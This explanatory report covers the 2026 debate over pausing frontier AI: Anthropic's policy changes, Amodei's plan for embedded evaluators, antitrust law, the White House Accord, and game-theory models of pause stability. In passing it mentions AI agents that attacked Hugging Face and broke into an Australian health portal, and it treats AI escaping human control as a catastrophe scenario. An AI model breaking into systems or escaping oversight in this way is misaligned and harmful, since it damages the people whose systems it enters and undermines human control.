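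Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned it in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to wait would also want to know what Anthropic's chips were doing during the delay and how soon the company could start again.

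### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them, regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

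The new condition makes some sense. If a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, it loses customers and influence and may not make anyone safer. But if the leading developers are usually only a few months apart, as Amodei says, the condition will seldom be met. It is also least likely to be met when the race is closest, which is probably when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

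Anthropic's later actions were more cautious than the policy required. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. The November delay was also voluntary. He calls such measures experiments, so Anthropic can end them whenever it likes. Rivals therefore can't count on such a pause lasting, even if they want to join it.

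According to Tech Trenches, an earlier Anthropic offer to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. The blogger dismisses it as a promise the company would never have to keep. That worry is fair if only one company makes such an offer. If all the leading developers made it and could check one another, their conditional promises would amount to a joint pause. Amodei's September 2026 plan was an attempt to get closer to this.

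### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to control it. Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet. He thought an extra year or two of study could now greatly reduce the risk, whereas a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

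Amodei began with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give outside experts the same kind of access its employees have, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. He compared these evaluators to the bank supervisors who work inside some large banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

The next step was "democratic coordination", in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support, because the law restricts what competitors may agree on. In the last step, global coordination, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and work out how to verify them. He thought companies and governments could pursue the steps in parallel.

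Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and promised to accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed to the right path. But Musk later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that trained stronger models and kept them to itself would still be racing, and outsiders would know less about its progress.

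Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together because companies could pause individually. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September.

AI company employees appealed to the US government in the July letter, which Amodei's essay links to and which is the source of the phrase "pacing the frontier." Employees can also put pressure on their own companies, since a company that loses its best researchers falls behind. In his second essay, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. Such pressure is probably more likely to get companies to use evaluators or publish risk reports than to accept a long pause, which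 would deprive researchers of the work many of them joined to do.

### What the embedded evaluators can do

Anthropic's evaluators started work about a month after the September essay. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions to protect things like customer data and some details of how the models work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

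Competitors may still doubt that the evaluators are neutral. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) notes that sceptics see too many personal and financial ties between METR and Anthropic. Many safety organisations employ former staff of the leading developers, and some accept free use of the developers' models. Anthropic has also been selective about outside testing. According to the legal news site Mondaq, Anthropic did not submit its Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, the first time a developer had skipped this step for a major model.

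With full access, six people could probably tell whether a company had started a large training run it had promised to postpone. They could therefore supply much of the detection a joint pause needs, at least inside companies that let them in. But they could not stop the run. They could publish what they found, and others would have to decide what to do.

### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

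Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal regardless of its effects. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train a larger model for a year, a court might well treat that as an agreement to limit output. Even if the court weighed the effects instead, the companies would struggle to argue that the pause benefited competition.

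In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a public-safety argument similar to the one the companies would want to make. A professional society had forbidden engineers to compete for work on price, arguing that low bids might lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and that such arguments belong in Congress. AI companies could reply that a pause addresses a risk to everyone, including people who never buy their products, but they could not count on a judge accepting this.

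European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. (Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.) AI companies would say their pact was different because it held back a technology that threatened the public rather than one that would have protected it. Article 101 exempts agreements that bring enough benefit to consumers, but only if the restriction is indispensable and does not eliminate competition from a substantial part of the market. That last condition would be hard to show for a pact of all the leading developers.

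In the United States, executives can go to prison for up to ten years for serious violations of competition law, and customers or competitors who win a lawsuit can collect three times their losses. EU fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Competition law also makes a secret or informal pact harder to enforce, because if one company resumed training early, the others could not expect a court to uphold an illegal agreement.

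Many kinds of safety cooperation carry much less risk:

- Companies can warn one another about security flaws. American competition authorities said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems.
- They can do joint research on safety, for which US law offers some protection against large damages.
- They can write a technical standard that each company remains free to exceed or ignore.
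- They can jointly ask Congress to impose a pause on all of them, because US law protects lobbying even by competitors.

A company can also read about a rival's pause and decide on its own to do the same. If Google had postponed its next model in response to Anthropic's delay, the copying alone would not have broken the Sherman Act. The legal risk would begin if executives at the two companies promised each other to wait, or exchanged confidential training dates to make sure that both did. So competition law allows companies to pause independently, but makes it risky for them to give each other the assurances that would help a pause last.

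### The waiver

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several competition experts agreed with him, because the law already allows some cooperation to prevent catastrophes.

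Amodei and Lehane may both be right, since companies need less legal protection to discuss security flaws than to agree on how fast to train. By October, companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares responsibility for enforcing competition law with the Justice Department. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both new regulations and an exemption from competition law. He argued that regulations make it harder for new companies to enter a market, while an exemption lets existing companies stop competing with each other. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving his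 personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

A month earlier, Ferguson had cited the near-weekly release of new models as evidence of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Supporters of a slowdown see the same releases as part of the danger. A competition regulator has no obvious way to settle this disagreement, because its job is to protect competition and the two sides disagree about whether there can be too much of it.

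The US government already has one way to protect cooperating companies from competition lawsuits. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement can cite it as a legal defence if they are sued. Officials used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Using it for an AI slowdown would stretch the law, and the attorney general would first have to find that no arrangement less restrictive of competition would achieve the same purpose. Still, it would protect the companies better than a reassuring speech from the FTC, because a speech cannot prevent states or private companies from suing.

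An American exemption would not protect the companies from Article 101, the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. But the European Commission enforces that ban, so it could tell the companies what kind of agreement it would accept. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that she would invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace frontier AI development.

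Most of the competition problem would disappear if governments ordered the pause, because companies that stop when the law requires it are not conspiring. However, the companies would then no longer be pausing on their own.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

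The one-page Accord commits each company to four layers of checks. The company must monitor its models, both in training and in use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team must check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must assess it too. A board committee must oversee the process and make sure any problems get fixed.

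The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, they did not agree on a single auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply while using very different tests. No public body receives the auditors' reports.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke it but did not explain what they would be. A company that publicly claimed to follow the Accord while ignoring it might face an FTC case for deceiving the public or a shareholder lawsuit. But a company could not break the Accord by training too fast, because the text sets no limit on training. This may be why Huang and Zuckerberg, who opposed a slowdown, were willing to sign.

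Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". That is a little harsh, since outside auditors and board committees could help managers discover that a model is dangerous, and might even persuade one company to pause. But that company would have no assurance that its rivals would wait while it fixed the problem.

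The president's signature does not settle the competition problem either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for a scheme to raise petrol prices, ruling that even if federal officials had known of the scheme and approved it, only Congress could give the companies immunity. AI companies could probably use their meetings under the Accord to discuss testing methods, but agreeing on training dates there would be as legally risky as anywhere else.

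### Who gains from industry rules?

Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July 2026 to create a standards body, with a launch planned by early 2027. The body would, among other things, define how companies report incidents. Görgen objects that the companies have a poor record of reporting their own incidents. He says OpenAI learned in August that an agent had broken into the Australian health portal, but told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

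Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, agrees that AI companies need more time to understand their inventions. But she argues that businesses that profit from a product should not be alone in deciding how much risk everyone else must accept. She would prefer the government to call for the slowdown, partly because people would trust its motives more. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, described Amodei's proposal as the latest attempt by established companies to shape the rules for everyone else.

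The timing of the essay did not help Amodei's case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, and the investor Bill Gurley both argued that a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage.

Their argument depends on who has to slow down. If only the leading companies pause, smaller competitors can catch up. If everyone has to pause, the leaders stay ahead and can keep selling the best existing models. Costly audits could also protect the leaders if smaller developers had to pay for them too. Amodei wants his proposed rules to apply only to frontier companies, which reduces the danger of shielding the leaders from competition. But a company that grows large enough to compete with Anthropic would then have to follow rules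 that Anthropic had helped write.

Amodei replied in September that laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, so companies should set standards in the meantime. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying this would work better with permanent embedded evaluators to check compliance. He had a good case on speed, since METR's staff were inside Anthropic by mid-October, when members of the House of Representatives had gone home to campaign for the midterm elections.

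By November, Amodei was saying that self-regulation was not enough, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. He wanted Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop altogether, found this offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the level he fears, in which case Anthropic's waiting periods would add a total of 12 weeks.

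The gap between 14 days and 90 days gives some idea of how long a company thinks it can wait if its competitors don't. Anthropic might accept a much longer wait if the law also imposed it on Google and OpenAI. It is harder to know whether Anthropic would still want the 90 days once a law was close to passing.

### Developers outside the pact

Even a pact among all the companies that signed the Accord would leave out Microsoft, Amazon, Europe's Mistral and all the Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies kept up their previous pace, the lead could disappear. Some Chinese companies reportedly train their models on the answers of American models, so they might slow down somewhat without newer American models to copy, but nobody knows by how much.

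Chinese developers also have little reason to join a pact on Amodei's terms. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. An American company cannot offer to lift the chip restrictions in exchange for a pause, because the US government controls them.

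Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could agree to stop training new ones, but users could keep modifying the copies they already had. Modifying a model usually takes far less computing power than training a new frontier model, though it normally produces smaller gains.

Olson reports that Chinese start-ups make most of the best open-weight models, and that some American businesses use them to save money and avoid depending on companies like OpenAI. If the leading American developers paused and raised their prices or withheld new models, more American businesses might switch to the Chinese models. The American government could then restrict those models to protect the pause, but Olson expects many businesses would revolt. Nvidia's Huang and Microsoft's Nadella both favour open-weight models, so the opposition would include two of the most powerful companies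 in the industry.

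## Why would governments keep going if all would gain from stopping?

Two governments may both prefer that neither builds more powerful AI, yet both build it. Each may be tempted to carry on while the other stops, or may be willing to stop but fear that the other won't. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these as two different games. A pause is much easier to keep in the second case.

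### Temptation and fear

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to stop frontier development or race, and racing carries no risk of catastrophe. Each rates the outcome from 0 (a catastrophe) to 10 (a safe and lasting lead). If both stop, the outcome is worth 6 to each. If both race, it is worth only 4 to each, because both spend a fortune and neither gets far ahead. If only one races, the outcome is worth 10 to that country and 2 to the other. The table lists A's score first.

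| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Country A scores higher by racing, whether country B stops (10 against 6) or races (4 against 2). The same is true for B, so both race and score 4, although both would score 6 if they stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop doesn't help, because each country would gain 4 points by breaking it while the other kept it. A central authority could remove that gain with a penalty of just over 4 points if it caught every violation, or just over 8 if it caught only half.

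Now suppose both governments believe that if either or both of them race, there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0, for example because an AI system escapes human control. That halves every score except the one for stopping together.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A now prefers to stop too (6 against 5). If B races, A still prefers to race (2 against 1), because the catastrophe may come anyway and A might as well have a chance of winning. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each government will stop without the threat of punishment if it is confident enough that the other will stop too. With these scores, A should stop if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

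The two tables differ only in how dangerous the governments think it is to win. The game changes when a country expects to gain no more from racing alone than from a joint stop. Here that happens at a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, because a 60 per cent chance of 10 is worth 6, the same as a joint stop. Above that level, governments need less trust in each other to stop as their estimate of the danger rises. At an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, A should stop even if it thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that B will.

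Governments may disagree about the danger. If government A sees none, it will race whatever government B does. B may fear a catastrophe and still race, because it can see that A won't stop. So one optimistic government is enough to keep both going. Persuading the US and Chinese governments of the danger could partly replace a central authority, but each would also have to know that the other was persuaded.

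A government might also think that AI's benefits make a race better than a joint pause. It would then face no dilemma and would see a pause simply as a loss.

Some restraints avoid the problem because a country gains from them whatever its rival does. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, Amir gives the example of requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force. A military whose systems can escalate a conflict without permission endangers itself first, so it has a reason to adopt the rule even if its rival doesn't. But a country that pauses AI development alone may fall behind.

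### Is pausing irrational?

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that no self-preserving government could choose to pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. Rivals usually keep long-running deals because a country that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. In the first table, a country that cheats gains 4 points once and then loses 2 in every later round, so cheating brings no net gain on average if the chance of another round is always at least two-thirds. But the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI might end the contest for good, and nobody could punish it afterwards.

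The post also relies on minimax regret, a rule under which people who can't estimate probabilities choose the option whose worst case they would regret least. A country that pauses might lose its independence forever, whereas a country caught cheating would suffer sanctions or perhaps an attack, which the post treats as a smaller loss.

A commenter replied that the winner might be the AI itself. A government that cheated would then lose along with everyone else, and would have no reason to cheat sooner rather than later, as in the second table. This also weakens the regret argument, because a country that started the catastrophe might regret that at least as much as defeat. The post's author answered that a pause would leave AI development to whoever worried least about safety. That seems right, but the problem arises when governments disagree about the danger. It doesn't show that a government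 that takes the danger seriously should race against another that does too.

### Two actors or twenty

A pause with more participants has more ways to fail. Suppose each one complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each participant:

| Participants | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
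| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.36 |

For twenty participants to be as reliable together as two, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.995.

The calculation assumes that governments decide independently, but they don't. Many would probably follow the United States and China, and would feel free to resume if either did. If all twenty always acted together, the chance of full compliance would be 0.95, but in the other 5 per cent of cases all of them would break the pause at once. If no two ever broke it together, the twenty 5 per cent chances would add up to 100 per cent, so one government would be certain to break it. The chance of full compliance could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.95, and 0.36 is only one value in that range.

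National law also reduces the number of independent decisions. Under a binding American law, whether all American developers comply would depend largely on one government, and the same is true in China. This is a good reason to count governments instead of companies, if those governments can enforce a pause at home.

Some breaches also matter more than others. A country with a few thousand chips and no leading developer could break the pause for years without reaching the frontier. Small countries matter more as hosts than as developers, because a developer that had to stop at home might rent a data centre abroad. They would also matter more as a pause went on, since chips get cheaper and better methods get more out of each one. It is therefore more useful to count only the actors that could overtake the paused developers before anyone could respond, and that number will probably grow.

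### How racers trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful teams would be if they were competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster for everyone.

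Each team also has a degree of enmity, $e$, towards the others. At 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, the teams settle on precautions that give a probability of disaster of

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

where $n$ is the number of teams. (If $\mu$ is at least $en$, the risk is zero.) Suppose $\mu$ is 1, so that dropping every precaution is worth as much as the whole difference between the weakest and the strongest possible team. Two teams with the greatest enmity then run a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and five such teams run an 80 per cent risk. If the two teams' enmity is only half as strong, they take full precautions.

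The danger can also rise when teams know more about capabilities. Suppose two teams have the greatest enmity, but $\mu$ is 2, so cutting corners matters less. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33 per cent, because a weak team takes risks to make up for its weakness. If each knows both, the risk is 42 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. But Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. For instance, when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own capability.

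Inspections could make a race more dangerous if the pause collapsed. They might reveal that two countries were almost level, and each would then know exactly how little time it could spare for safety. But the teams in the model can't agree to stop; they can only choose how carefully to race. The model therefore helps explain why a race is dangerous more than whether the racers could leave it.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

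Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that can stop, and follows them month by month. His leader starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and his follower is six months behind. Capability runs from 0 at that starting point to 1 for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's monthly progress is

$$\dot F_B = \underbrace{a_B\,e^{\gamma_B t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)}}_{\text{own research}} + \underbrace{\delta\,\max(F-F_B,\,0)}_{\text{diffusion}}$$

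Here $F$ is the leader's capability and $F_B$ the follower's. In the first part, $a_B$ is the follower's starting speed, $e^{\gamma_B t}$ grows as the follower adds computing power, and the ratio of $\phi$ terms measures how much faster research goes when researchers use better AI. The second part is knowledge that spreads from the leader, for instance through published methods or departing staff. It closes a share $\delta$ of the gap each month, and Gan sets $\delta$ at 10.6 per cent.

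When the leader halts, the follower at first gains quickly, because it has a lot to copy. As the gap closes there is less to copy, and the follower has to cover the last stretch with its own research. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. In a simplified version where research speed is constant,

$$\frac{\text{time to catch up}}{\text{lead}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

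where $u$ is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of its progress, $u$ is 4 and the follower needs about twice as long as the lead. If it supplies half, $u$ is 1 and the follower needs only about 1.4 times as long.

The follower's six-month lag and the 12 months it needs to catch a halted leader both come from the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A scenario has the United States and China pausing together. Gan calculated that both numbers hold if diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The 12 months are therefore an assumption of the model, and its interesting results concern what happens afterwards.

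### Why the time to respond shrinks

In the model, both countries freeze their AI capability during a pause but continue to install chips, which they can use to serve customers and study safety. Computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. After a two-year pause, each country has 16 times as much computing power and can do research four times as fast. A follower that secretly restarts then needs only 5.74 months to catch the frozen leader, compared with 8.61 months if it restarts after one year.

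That catch-up time, minus any delay in restarting, is the leader's response window. To see whether a pause survives as the window shrinks, Gan gives each country four payoffs: 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it alone advances and gets away with it, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. They are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. He derived them from assumptions that include a risk of catastrophe of 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

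If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and both fall back to the race payoff of 1.0. A country that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if it is caught in time and 3.2 if it is not. Cooperation is worth 2.5, so a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time makes cheating no better than complying.

A 32 per cent chance of detection gets harder to reach as the time available for detection shortens. With a 12-month window, the countries need enough monitoring to produce about 0.032 findings a month against a cheat. By month 18 the window is shorter, and they need 0.054. Each country pays for this monitoring and won't spend more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause over a race. At Gan's assumed cost, 1.5 buys at most 0.056 findings a month, which deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.89 months. The window is shorter than that after month 18.9.

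| Change to the model | Last month in which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting after an alarm takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power and copies nothing | Never |

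When monitoring costs half as much, the pause doesn't necessarily break down at month 31.8, because by then too little of Gan's 36-month example remains for a cheat to catch up, and the model no longer applies. Cheaper monitoring makes a large difference in the other cases too. It would allow an agreement even with a follower that had the leader's computing power and could catch up in 4.4 months.

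A pause that deters cheating in this sense might still feel very unsafe. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Gan's formula implies that cutting that rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Governments would have to trust that their rivals were calculating as the model assumes. Even after signing the agreement, both would race if each expected the other to.

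### When the danger is too great or too small

The threat to restart has to be believable. In the broader scenario from which Gan took his inputs, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a well-kept 36-month pause has a 2.3 per cent chance. A leader that discovered cheating might then prefer to stay paused, because joining the race would make things worse. The rival could predict this and would have no reason to fear detection. The same problem would appear in the second payoff table if a second racer raised the danger from 50 to 80 per cent, because A would score 0.8 by racing alongside B but 1 by letting B race alone.

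Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable and the threat more believable. With the scenario's high risks and monitoring at its assumed cost, the pause works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan lowers a race's chance of catastrophe to 28 per cent, the leader would restart from the first day. But a pause is then worth less to both countries, so they would stop paying for the monitoring almost immediately.

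Fear makes a joint stop more attractive, but great fear can also discourage a government from restarting the race when another government cheats. A pause would then need some other penalty for cheating, such as cutting off the cheater's supply of chips.

### Could the leader stop alone?

In the model, a leader can pause without an agreement for up to 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If it spends that year on safety research, the global chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent, nearly as much as if both countries had paused for a year (27 per cent). A joint pause can last longer, however, and after two years the chance falls to 7 per cent.

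These improvements depend heavily on assuming that the danger ends as soon as one country reaches the most advanced level, perhaps because it can then stop its rival's AI from doing harm. If the rival carries on and remains dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is still 79 per cent with the two-year pause.

Slowing down can be worse than either racing or stopping. One rule in the model makes researchers work with an AI model from some months earlier, much like the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose. If the leader has no rival, the rule cuts its chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 68 per cent. If a follower is racing, the rule raises the global chance from 80 to 87 per cent, because the delay comes late, when the systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. This gives governments a reason to be wary of restraining only their own companies, though the result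 depends on assumed numbers for both countries' safety.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only two players, each a country that acts as a single decision-maker. It leaves out companies lobbying for an exemption and third countries hosting their machines. It also covers a single round of decisions, while real governments would keep renegotiating. Renegotiation could make cooperation easier, because each side would have more future benefits to lose, but false alarms and private intelligence could make it harder.

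Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations and says some of them have no evidence behind them. The length of the pause depends heavily on the likely result of a race. If the leader would win 55 per cent of the strategic prize instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the pause would last only to month 10.8. The monitoring costs also include only resources. They would be higher if they included Coe and Vaynman's point that inspectors may learn how to attack the country they inspect.

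The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious defeat. But if a follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if it could use that lead before then, for example to cripple the leader's data centres. The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how long a treaty would last. The example is more useful for showing that a country's visible lead can stay the same while its time to react runs out.

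### How far behind is China?

The model's six-month lag is close to most estimates of the real gap between American and Chinese AI. Using an index that combines many tests, the research institute Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In June 2026, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

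The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI also thought the gap was widening. The Decoder suggests CAISI probably has a political agenda and notes that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap.

Test scores can make the gap look much smaller. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), it had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3 per cent difference on LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year (*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, The Business Times, 2026). DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. These results are consistent with a lag of several months, because a newer model may add only a few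 points to a score that is already above 80, so a small difference can take a long time to close.

The latest reports suggest that China is losing ground. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, estimates that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, citing tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and stronger defences against distillation. On one index combining many tests, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, though part of the drop came from a change in the tests.

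Figures for open-weight models point in the same general direction, though they compare open models with closed ones, not countries. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap is wider for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that China's GLM-5.3 performs at the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

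These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, so the true American lead may at times have been longer. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

Even an accurate estimate of the gap in months wouldn't tell a government how long it had to respond to cheating. With the same six-month lag, Gan's follower could need 12 months or only 4.4, depending on its computing power and how much it copies. Nobody has a good measurement of how much China copies, and several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. If Chinese progress slows sharply as American companies block distillation, that will be some evidence for the longer response time.

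### Is there really a race?

*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian of the policy institute GovAI, argues that American fear of China has more to do with psychology than with what Chinese models can do. Amodei had written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks they mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. As a result, the need to get ahead first can always be used to argue against slowing down.

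Chinese and American aims may also differ. Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. China's "AI Plus" programme fits his account. If Chan is right, Beijing would lose less from a halt to frontier training than Washington imagines, provided Chinese companies could keep using existing models.

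But Beijing's priorities could change if it came to believe that AGI was close, and its companies are already more ambitious than it is. DeepSeek's founder has said his company is aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive made it the company's main AI goal in 2025. Chan also told Congress that Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted to use AI for attack and defence. These agencies would benefit from stronger models whatever the civilian planners intended.

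The U.S. government describes AI as a race. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades, but it also says the two countries have "divergent national strategies". Both can be true, because countries can compete for power with different kinds of AI and still use each other's progress to justify their own.

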